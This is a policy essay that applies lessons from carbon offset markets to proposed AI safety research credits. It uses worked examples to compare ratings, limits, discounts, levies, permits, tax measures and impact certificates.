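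The SBTi has since updated its net-zero standard for companies. Hickok (2026) argues in *The SBTi's new standard could trigger a carbon credit supply crunch* that the update signals demand and should prompt companies to sign agreements for future supplies of high-quality credits. Hickok runs Climate Impact Partners, which sells credits, so the warning is also a sales pitch. Still, a shortage of labelled credits is plausible, since only four months' worth are for sale. High prices would encourage people to start good projects, but would also encourage sellers of bad ones to seek the label.

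Before these changes, most of the largest buyers relied on cheap, low-quality credits, according to a study cited in 10 New Insights in Climate Science. The study covered the 20 companies that bought the most voluntary credits between 2020 and 2023. Many of these low-quality credits came from projects that had begun issuing credits ten or more years earlier, so buying them did little to start new projects.

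Companies also use credits in ways that these rules are meant to prevent. Kim (2026) studied companies after an agency had downgraded their environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. Those for which cutting emissions would have been expensive retired more offsets instead. Companies that faced little outside scrutiny retired larger amounts of cheap, low-quality offsets. Voluntary rules probably influence these companies least, because few people check their claims.

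### Whether buyers now pay for quality

Higher-rated credits sell for more. According to BeZero Carbon's *Towards efficiency*, credits it rated A or above cost on average about 80% more than other rated credits after it launched its ratings in 2022, and around 200% more by late 2023. MSCI's *2025 State of Integrity in the Global Carbon Credit Market* reports that its price index for high-integrity credits rose from twice its low-integrity index in 2024 to more than four times. BeZero and MSCI both sell ratings, so they benefit if people believe ratings move prices. But traders and project developers told S&P Global much the same. Some buyers now treat a high rating as a prerequisite, according to S&P Global's *Ratings agencies' roles in carbon removal technologies growing; shaping demand, pricing* (2025).

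Buyers have shifted as well. Green Earth's *Quality premiums surge as BeZero analysis reveals a maturing carbon landscape* gives these shares of all retired credits:

| BeZero rating | 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A to AAA | 10% | 22% |
| C or D | 31% | 17% |

These figures show that buyers pay attention to ratings, but not whether the ratings are correct. A company that followed BeZero would have paid extra for Keo Seima credits, which Calyx gave its lowest grade. Choosing better credits from the existing stock raises the average quality of retired credits, but the atmosphere benefits only if higher prices lead someone to start a good project or drop a bad one.

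Other price data are less encouraging. *The Market for Voluntary Carbon Offsets*, a study of one leading dealer's sales, found prices from a few cents to $100 a tonne. Credits from the least reliable project types, which often had other benefits such as helping local people, cost twice as much as credits from trusted industrial projects. This doesn't necessarily contradict the agencies, because buyers may prefer forests and stoves to chemical plants and still pay more for a well-rated forest than for a badly rated one. But it does mean that a high price alone is a poor guide to quality.

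Scandals also affect prices. After the press investigation of January 2023, prices of Verra's REDD+ credits fell by 85%, according to Wawrzynowicz and colleagues. Such a drop hurts good projects as well as bad ones unless buyers can tell them apart.

Good projects were still scarce in 2024, when MSCI (2024) rated more than 4,000 and put fewer than 10% in its A to AAA band. MSCI saw early signs of improvement, but its grades come from a rules-based assessment of each project, so a project can earn a better grade by following better procedures.

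Researchers could settle the question by repeating the forest and cookstove studies on credits issued under the new rules, but that will take time. The council's approvals up to early 2026 were mostly for new versions with very few credits (ICVCM, *Integrity Council announces assessment decisions on Reforestation, Improved Forest Management*), and a forest project needs several years of results before anyone can compare it with similar forests.

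### Whether offsets can be repaired

Mark Kenber of VCMI and Kaya Axelsson of Oxford Net Zero used to hold opposing views on carbon credits. In *The carbon credits debate is finally shifting* (2026), they write that they now largely agree on how companies should use credits, and that integrity is "noticeably improving" on both the supply and the demand side. Kenber's organisation wrote some of the rules, but there is evidence for part of the claim about integrity. The council has refused methodologies that produced many bad credits, owners of new REDD+ projects have less control over their baselines, and buyers pay more for higher ratings.

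Romm and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in their review. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025) summarises the review as finding quality problems that are persistent and structurally difficult to resolve. The 2025 paper also identifies big companies' steady demand for cheap credits as a key reason the problems continue.

The pessimists have the better argument about baselines. The new rules change who estimates what would have happened without a project, but somebody still has to estimate it, and owners can still use what they know about their projects to decide whether to join. Cames and colleagues also found that better rules failed to improve the CDM as a whole.

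The optimists have a point about projects such as capturing methane from coal mines, where credits provide most of the return and an auditor can easily tell that the owner needs them. A market limited to such projects might work reasonably well, but it would be much smaller than today's and would still need caps like the ones that limited gaming at refrigerant plants.

The two sides are also partly answering different questions, because bad credits do much less harm when companies buy them in addition to cutting their own emissions, as VCMI and the SBTi recommend, than when they buy them instead of cutting.

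### Grading AI companies

No one rates AI safety credits, because none exist, but the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, grades the companies that might buy them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each area, choosing for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results on a scale where an A is worth 4 points:

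| Company | Overall grade | Points | Grade for existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

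The existential safety column is the most relevant to credits. It covers a company's plans for preventing a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, and two of its four indicators are the company's own technical safety research and its support for outside safety research.

The experts worked mainly from public material, such as research papers, test results and the documents that companies publish with new models. The institute also sent the companies a survey, and the five that answered took the top five places. Better-run companies may be more willing to answer, but the method also favours companies that do, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators and the answers give the experts more evidence. A company that does good work but says little about it would look worse than it is. Public documents can also make a company look better than it is, as METR found when it read the internal version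 of Anthropic's August risk report.

The index grades how a company behaves, so the grade doesn't need to depend on whether the company would have done its safety research anyway. Research done for commercial reasons still makes the company's products safer and can fairly count towards its grade. But an outside lab's credits have value only if the lab would not have done the work otherwise.

### What a rating of safety credits would need

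Suppose an agency rates the 40 units that the hypothetical developer bought. It finds that only 30 of them are really safety research, and that the lab already had grants for 20 of those. That leaves 10 units of new safety research, so *a* is 0.25 and the developer's total is 70. An agency could not work this out from the lab's published papers. It would need:

- The lab's budgets, grant applications and hiring plans from before the sale, ideally in the form in which the lab sent them to other funders.
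- The code and data behind each unit, along with reviewers who know the topic well enough to tell safety research from capabilities research.
- Information on where newly hired researchers came from and whether their old employers replaced them.
- Access to current models, so that the agency can lower a rating when a method stops working.

Labs might refuse to share some of this with a company that sells its findings. An agency could publish a rating and keep the grant applications confidential, but then outsiders could not check its reasoning. Wawrzynowicz and colleagues had the same problem with carbon ratings.

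The agency should publish a number for each batch of credits instead of a letter, because people could later check a number. For example, if labs entered a lottery for the right to sell credits, people could compare the ratings with what the losing labs did. A rating of 0.25 would mean that the agency expected those labs to do 75% of the planned research without the money. If they did 90% of it, the true figure would be 0.10, and the agency's rating would have been far too high.

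Subscriptions would be a poor way to fund an agency that rates safety research credits. A carbon rating agency can sell to many traders, marketplaces and companies, but if only six AI companies owed safety research, an agency that displeased one could lose a sixth of its income. A company that buys credits to meet a legal duty also has little reason to pay for bad news about them. A fee on each credit could fund both the agency and the auditors.

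## Deciding what a purchased safety credit may count for

The hypothetical developer could learn from a good rating how much new research its 40 credits paid for. The regulator would still have to decide how much of the developer's own work those credits may replace. A strict rule on this can limit the damage from bad credits even if nobody knows how bad they are.

### What the 40 credits add up to

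Suppose the outside lab's credits have several faults at once. All the shares are invented:

1. Only 75% of the 40 units are really safety research, and the rest is capabilities research with a safety label. This leaves 30 units.
2. The lab would have done half of those 30 without the credit money. This leaves 15.
3. Some of the lab's new staff came from other safety groups, whose output fell by 3 units (20% of the 15). This leaves 12.

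The whole calculation is

40 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 12

The developer had a duty of 100 units. It did 60 itself and bought 40 credits, but only 12 of those credits represent new research, a share *a* of 12/40, or 0.3. Its duty has therefore led to only 72 units of research.

Each fault alone would have done less damage. The total would have been 90 with only mislabelled research, 80 with only the additionality problem, and 92 with only the displacement.

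Multiplying the shares is correct here because each share applies to what the previous step left. Suppose an auditor instead reports that 10 of the 40 units were mislabelled and that 20 of the 40 would have happened anyway. If all 10 are among the 20, then 20 good units remain instead of 15, and the total after displacement is 76. The programme would have to check the same units for both faults to know which total is right.

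### Limits, discounts and credits on top

Using the same credits, different rules give very different totals:

| Rule | Units the developer does itself | Credits it buys | New research from the credits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits can replace any amount | 60 | 40 | 12 | 72 |
| Credits can replace at most 10 units | 90 | 10 | 3 | 93 |
| Each credit counts as 0.3 units | 60 | 133 | 40 | 100 |
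| Credits only count on top of the full duty | 100 | 40 | 12 | 112 |

A limit works without anyone knowing *a*. The total is 100 if the credits are perfect and 90 if they are all worthless. The regulator can set the limit at the largest shortfall it could accept in the worst case. The AI Futures Project suggests a similar way to introduce its minimum share of compute for safety research, starting at around 5%, which is low enough to do no great harm even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities.

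Requiring a company to meet its full safety duty first is the safest rule for protecting the total amount of safety work, but it removes most of the reason to buy credits. A company that gains only a good reputation from credits may buy very few, and the outside lab would then earn little from them.

The discount makes up for the bad credits only if 0.3 is the right rate and stays right when the developer buys 133 credits instead of 40. Suppose sellers meet most of the extra demand by relabelling work they were already doing, so that only 10% of the additional 93 credits represent new research. The 133 credits then produce about 21 new units, and the total is 81. If the regulator notices and cuts the discount rate to 0.16, the developer needs 250 credits, and an even smaller share of the next 117 may represent new research.

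The discount can also make the credits worse by lowering their price. If a unit of in-house research costs the developer $50, it will pay up to $50 for a credit that counts in full, but only $15 for one that counts as 0.3. At that price, only labs that would do the work anyway will sell, because the others need $30 a credit. The others would sell only if in-house research cost the developer at least $100 a unit.

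### Paying into a research fund

A levy separates the payment from any particular piece of research. A developer that does only 60 units could pay into a public fund to cover another 40, and an expert panel would award grants from the fund. An auditor can easily check the payment. The developer has no reason to look for cheap research because it doesn't choose the labs. The panel can also turn down applicants whose research is already funded.

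The panel still has to ask whether each lab would have done the work without the grant. Suppose the panel chooses better than the developer did, so that 90% of the 40 units are safety research and 70% of those are additional, and the same 20% is lost to displacement. The fund then adds 40 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 20 units, which brings the total to 80.

The levy might also replace other funding. If a government cuts its yearly safety research funding by $600 when the levy brings in $1,200, the field gains only $600, even if every grant goes to a lab that needs it. A charity that stops funding a lab because the levy now pays for it does less harm if it moves its money to another safety lab.

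If developers pay the levy on top of a full duty of 100, these problems waste money but can't reduce the total below 100. With the same grants, the total would be 120.

### Selling research that a company was doing anyway

Credits can also fail when all the research is genuine and the auditors make no mistakes. Suppose two developers each owe 100 units a year. Without a duty, developer A would do 60 and developer B would do 140. The regulator lets B sell the 40 units that it does beyond its duty:

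| | No duty | Duty without trading | Duty with trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Developer B | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Total | 200 | 240 | 200 |

With trading, A buys 40 credits from B and both companies meet their duties, but the scheme adds no research. B gets paid for work it had already planned, and A avoids doing 40 units of research.

Russia and Ukraine were in B's position under the Kyoto Protocol. The treaty let them emit as much as they had in 1990, but their industries had shrunk so much since then that their emissions were already far below that level when it took effect. Cancelling spare allowances to back Joint Implementation credits therefore cost them little, just as selling 40 units costs B nothing.

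In general, if companies can trade freely, the total is the larger of their combined duties and the amount they would have done anyway. Without trading, each company does the larger of its own duty and the amount it had planned. If the duty were 130 units each instead of 100, the total would be 260 with trading and 270 without, so trading would do little harm. But the regulator would have to keep the duty ahead of what companies were planning. If both companies then doubled their plans, from 60 and 140 units to 120 and 280, a duty of 130 each would again add nothing if they could trade.

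The regulator could also forbid obligated developers from selling credits, so that only outside labs could sell. This would stop B, but an outside lab that was growing anyway could still sell work it had already planned.

### How carbon rules limited offsets

California has always limited the share of a company's emissions that offsets can cover under its cap. The limit was 8% until 2020 and 4% from 2021 to 2025, and it is 6% from 2026 to 2030. Since 2021, at least half of the offsets a company uses have had to come from projects that directly benefit the state's environment.

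A small share of a company's emissions can be a large share of the cuts it must make. Suppose a company emits 100 tonnes and has allowances for only 90. If it can use offsets for 8% of its emissions, it can emit almost 98 tonnes, covered by 90 allowances and nearly 8 offsets. The offsets would replace almost four-fifths of the 10-tonne cut. Even with a 6% limit, they would replace more than half. A limit of 10 units of credits on a duty of 100 units of safety research avoids this problem because both numbers measure research, so credits can replace at most a tenth of the duty.

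The EU instead capped the use of international credits in its cap-and-trade system at half of the emissions reductions planned for 2008 to 2020. That limit was still high enough to let in hundreds of millions of Joint Implementation credits. Since 2021, companies in the system have not been able to use international credits.

The EU now plans to use international credits again, but for its overall climate target. It aims to cut emissions by 90% by 2040, which Geden, Brazzola and colleagues (2026) call a key step forward in *EU Climate Policy to 2040*. International credits may supply up to 5 percentage points of this, measured against 1990 emissions. If the EU used the full amount and only 16% of the credits were real, the cut would be 85.8% instead of 90%. Because of the limit, the cut would still be 85% if none of the credits were real.

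The European Commission still has to draw up a legal framework for buying and using international carbon credits, according to Oeko-Institut's *International credits and post-2030 national climate targets*. Oeko-Institut's *Using international carbon credits towards the EU 2040 target* looks at when the EU should buy credits and how the selling countries' emissions accounts should reflect the sales. It also considers using some credits as climate finance, money to help poorer countries deal with climate change. If the EU bought credits for that purpose and met its target with its own emissions cuts, bad credits would waste money but wouldn't weaken the target.

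Another option is to fund results abroad through something like the levy. Das's *EU can fund climate results abroad for more credible carbon credits* describes a proposal for reward funds that would pay countries or regions in the developing world for measurable emissions cuts. As with Verra's regional baselines, someone would still have to estimate what emissions would have been without the money.

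Washington State also limits offsets, and it removes one allowance from its cap for every offset that companies use. If 1,000 tonnes of allowances are available and companies use 50 offsets, the state removes 50 allowances. Total emissions under the cap then stay at 1,000 tonnes even if the offsets are bad, and good offsets reduce emissions further.

A safety research programme could copy this by adding the units a developer covers with credits to its duty for the next year. The hypothetical developer would do 60 units this year and 140 the next, for a total of 200, and its credits would add 12 more. It would have an extra year to hire people and free up chips, but it would still have to do all the work. The rule would fail if the developer could also use credits to cover the units carried over, because it could then keep putting them off.

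### Permits, taxes and fees

Several existing proposals for AI avoid much of this trouble because they don't let a company count someone else's research as its own.

Christoph suggests that a regulator cap the computing power available for high-stakes training runs and require permits for it. Independent evaluations would determine how many permits each run needs. For example, a run that uses 1,000 units of compute might need 800 permits if the developer has strong safeguards and 1,200 if it has weak ones. The number of permits depends on how risky the run is, regardless of whether the developer would have had the safeguards anyway.

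The evaluations do have to be accurate. If every developer got the 20% reduction for safeguards that did little, companies could use 12,500 units of compute under a cap of 10,000 permits. A cap set too high would also achieve nothing, as with the spare Kyoto allowances. Christoph acknowledges that carbon markets suffered from over-allocation and "questionable offsets". He would spend some of the permit auction revenue on audits and safety-relevant public goods in countries that lack them. As with the levy, someone else might have paid for these anyway.

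Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, propose a set of tax measures. According to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, they want to:

- reward basic and applied research on AI safety
- give consumers a tax credit for buying safe AI products
- impose rising tax penalties on companies that don't comply
- spend the money from the penalties on public safety research.

Like the proposed AI security tax credit, the research reward would pay for work that companies had already planned. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) suggests that the US tax authority could guard against relabelled research by requiring detailed documentation and using industry benchmarks. This could help with the 25% of the hypothetical credits that aren't safety research, but it wouldn't show which of the others were additional. The consumer credit would also go to people who would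 have bought the safer product anyway. The penalties don't have this problem, because a company pays for being unsafe regardless of what it had planned.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, and that the government cover the cost of certain disasters in return. The fee would depend on how risky experts, including the developers themselves, think the run is, and a scoring method would reward honest answers. A developer could lower its fee by making its training runs safer, no matter who did the research behind the improvement.

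Trout would spend the fees on safety research by matching what developers choose to give to particular projects. The matching formula, called quadratic financing, sets a project's total funding at

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

where each *c* is one developer's contribution. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the fund pays $12 million. If a single developer gives $4 million, the project gets (√4)² = $4 million, and the fund adds nothing.

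The formula favours research that many companies want but none would pay for alone, because its competitors would benefit too. This is a sensible guess at which work needs outside money, but it doesn't show whether the four developers would have funded the project without the match. A developer could also cheat by splitting $4 million equally among four fake donors to get $16 million for its project, so the fund would have to check who the donors were.

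The AI Futures Project's option of donating compute to non-profits is closest to a credit scheme. If a non-profit would have rented the same number of chips anyway, the donation saves it money but may not lead to more research. The proposal does more to discourage companies from relabelling capabilities research as safety research, because the code and results would be public. A company that did this would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might keep their most important code out of the experiments to avoid publishing it, making the research less relevant to their real models.

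### Certificates for work that succeeds

An impact certificate is a tradable record of work meant to do good. Researchers can sell shares in it to investors, who hope that a charity or another funder will buy the shares at a higher price if the work succeeds. The funder then pays only for successes, and researchers with a risky idea can raise money from people who believe in it.

The Hypercerts Foundation (2023) drafted a design in which each certificate records who did what and when, but not how much good it did. For example, a certificate might record that someone protected 200 trees in 2022. One evaluator might estimate that this kept 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere, and another might find that some of the trees were unhealthy and estimate 4. Buyers can see both estimates and any later ones.

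Under this design, evaluators must decide whether the work would have happened anyway. Selling certificates after the work is finished makes that especially hard to judge, because a payment can't cause something that has already happened. The work is additional only if the researchers did it because they expected somebody to pay for it later.

Each certificate also lists the rights it grants, which always include the right to publicly display support for the work. A safety credit could likewise list whether it includes the right to count the work towards a legal duty, which would be worth much more.

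A common worry about impact certificates is that buyers will reward lucky successes and ignore the harm that a project could have done. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing either 100 units of good or 150 units of harm. On average it does 25 units of harm, so nobody should start it. But if its certificates sell for $100 after a success and are worthless otherwise, they bring in $50 on average, and if the project costs $30, investors can expect a $20 profit. Certificates may attract many projects like this, because careful funders have already turned them down.

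Supporters reply that buyers should pay for the good that a well-informed person would have expected from the project at the start, however well it turned out. The certificates above would then be worth nothing even after a success, and investors would avoid them. Supporters also point out that investors might wait years for a buyer, which would discourage large bets, and that ordinary funders back harmful projects by mistake too.

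The rule could work, but only if nearly every buyer follows it, because the price depends on the least careful funder with enough money. In the example, investors make money on average if there is more than a 60% chance that somebody will pay the full $100 for a success. If five funders decide independently and each has a 20% chance of paying it, there is a 67% chance that at least one will.

AI safety credits could have the same problem. Suppose a lab studies how to detect deception by training a model to deceive people. The work might produce a valuable paper, or the model might leak and help criminals. A programme that issued credits for finished papers would reward the lab for the paper but not penalise it for a leak.

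The Hypercerts Foundation advises against paying for results afterwards if the work could do significant harm, because an open market can't fine anyone. A government programme could impose fines, review risky projects before they begin, or require a deposit. *AI Cap-and-Trade* suggests a deposit for AI companies, returned with interest if their model causes no safety problems within a set period.

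### Donations to make up for using AI

Some people donate to AI safety charities to offset the harm they think they cause by paying for a chatbot. They reason that subscriptions increase an AI company's revenue and valuation, so it can raise more money and build dangerous AI sooner.

A rough calculation from 2025 put the average donation needed to offset each dollar spent on a subscription at $0.87, or about $17 a month for a $20 plan. The median was only $0.06, because a few very costly scenarios pull up the average. Much of the uncertainty comes from the cost of offsetting all the harm AI companies do. The calculation assumed this would take 10 to 100 times current spending on AI safety, which it estimated at $30 million to $100 million a year. The resulting range is $300 million to $10 billion a year, and both ends are little more than guesses.

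The calculation assumes that a donated dollar does as much good as the average dollar already spent on AI safety. If the charity would have found the money elsewhere, the donation does less. An offset also adds nothing if the donor would have given the money anyway, as when someone who already gives $1,000 a year decides to call $240 of it an offset.

A person who subscribes to an AI service isn't required to do or fund safety research, so a worthless offset does harm mainly if it makes them feel free to spend more on AI. People also disagree about whether paying for something good can ever excuse doing something harmful. An AI company that buys credits to meet a legal duty doesn't need to settle that question, because the law would define what it must do.

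### When the benefits outweigh the shortfall

There are good reasons to move some safety research out of AI companies. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply because it has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to competitors. In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine learning experts said safety research should have higher priority. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, suggests requiring AI companies to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own together, which could pay for research they all need. But Trout admits that such an insurer wouldn't fund speculative ideas unrelated to its members' existing products.

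Published research can be worth more than research that a company keeps to itself. If six companies each spend a unit developing the same test for hidden goals in secret, they have used six units to get what one published unit could have given all of them. Let *v* be the value of a unit of new outside research compared with a unit of in-house research. Letting credits replace in-house work then makes up for the shortfall if

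*a* × *v* ≥ 1

With *a* at 0.3, outside research has to be worth at least 3.3 times as much as the work it replaces. The test for hidden goals could be worth that much, but research on a company's own unreleased models is unlikely to be, since outside labs usually can't study them. The regulator could also get much of this benefit without credits by making companies publish their in-house research, which would bring *v* closer to 1.

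Credits that cost less than in-house research can still cost more per unit of new research. Suppose in-house research costs $50 a unit and credits cost $30. If only 30% of the credited research is new (*a* = 0.3), each unit of new research bought through credits costs $30/0.3 = $100, twice the in-house cost. At this price, credits would be cheaper only if *a* were above 0.6. Even then, the savings would go to the developer unless the regulator also raised the amount of research it requires.

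A developer that buys credits also keeps its own chips for other uses. In Gan's model of a leading lab, moving compute from capability research to safety research delays more capable models, which gives safety research more time. Taking the compute from customers instead causes no delay. So even perfect credits could be a poor substitute for in-house work if the developer would have taken the chips from capability research. Credits may also have an advantage in this model, because safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger from every later model. If outside labs could start this year and the developer would need a year to hire, buying some research might be better than waiting.

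Without credits, lawmakers might have passed a weaker duty. The 72 units in the example would be an improvement if that duty were 70 units, but not if it were 80. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* notes that even light rules for AI face organised resistance from the technology industry, and recommends tax credits and government purchasing as easier to pass. That resistance makes a weaker duty plausible, but companies that oppose a duty also have a reason to exaggerate how hard it would be to pass without credits.

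Credits could be most useful as a way to pay independent groups, which can study problems that a developer might prefer to ignore. But a group that sells credits depends on the developers that buy them, and a developer can choose a group that won't embarrass it. A fund would protect the groups' independence better than credit sales would.

Suppose the regulator requires 90 units of in-house research and a payment to the fund for 40 outside units at $30 each. The developer spends 90 × $50 + 40 × $30 = $5,700, compared with $5,000 for doing all 100 units itself. If the fund's grants add 20 units, the total is 110, at about $52 a unit. If the grants add only 12, the total is 102, at about $56 a unit. If they add nothing, the total is 90. For a somewhat higher price, the regulator would get researchers who don't work for the companies they study.
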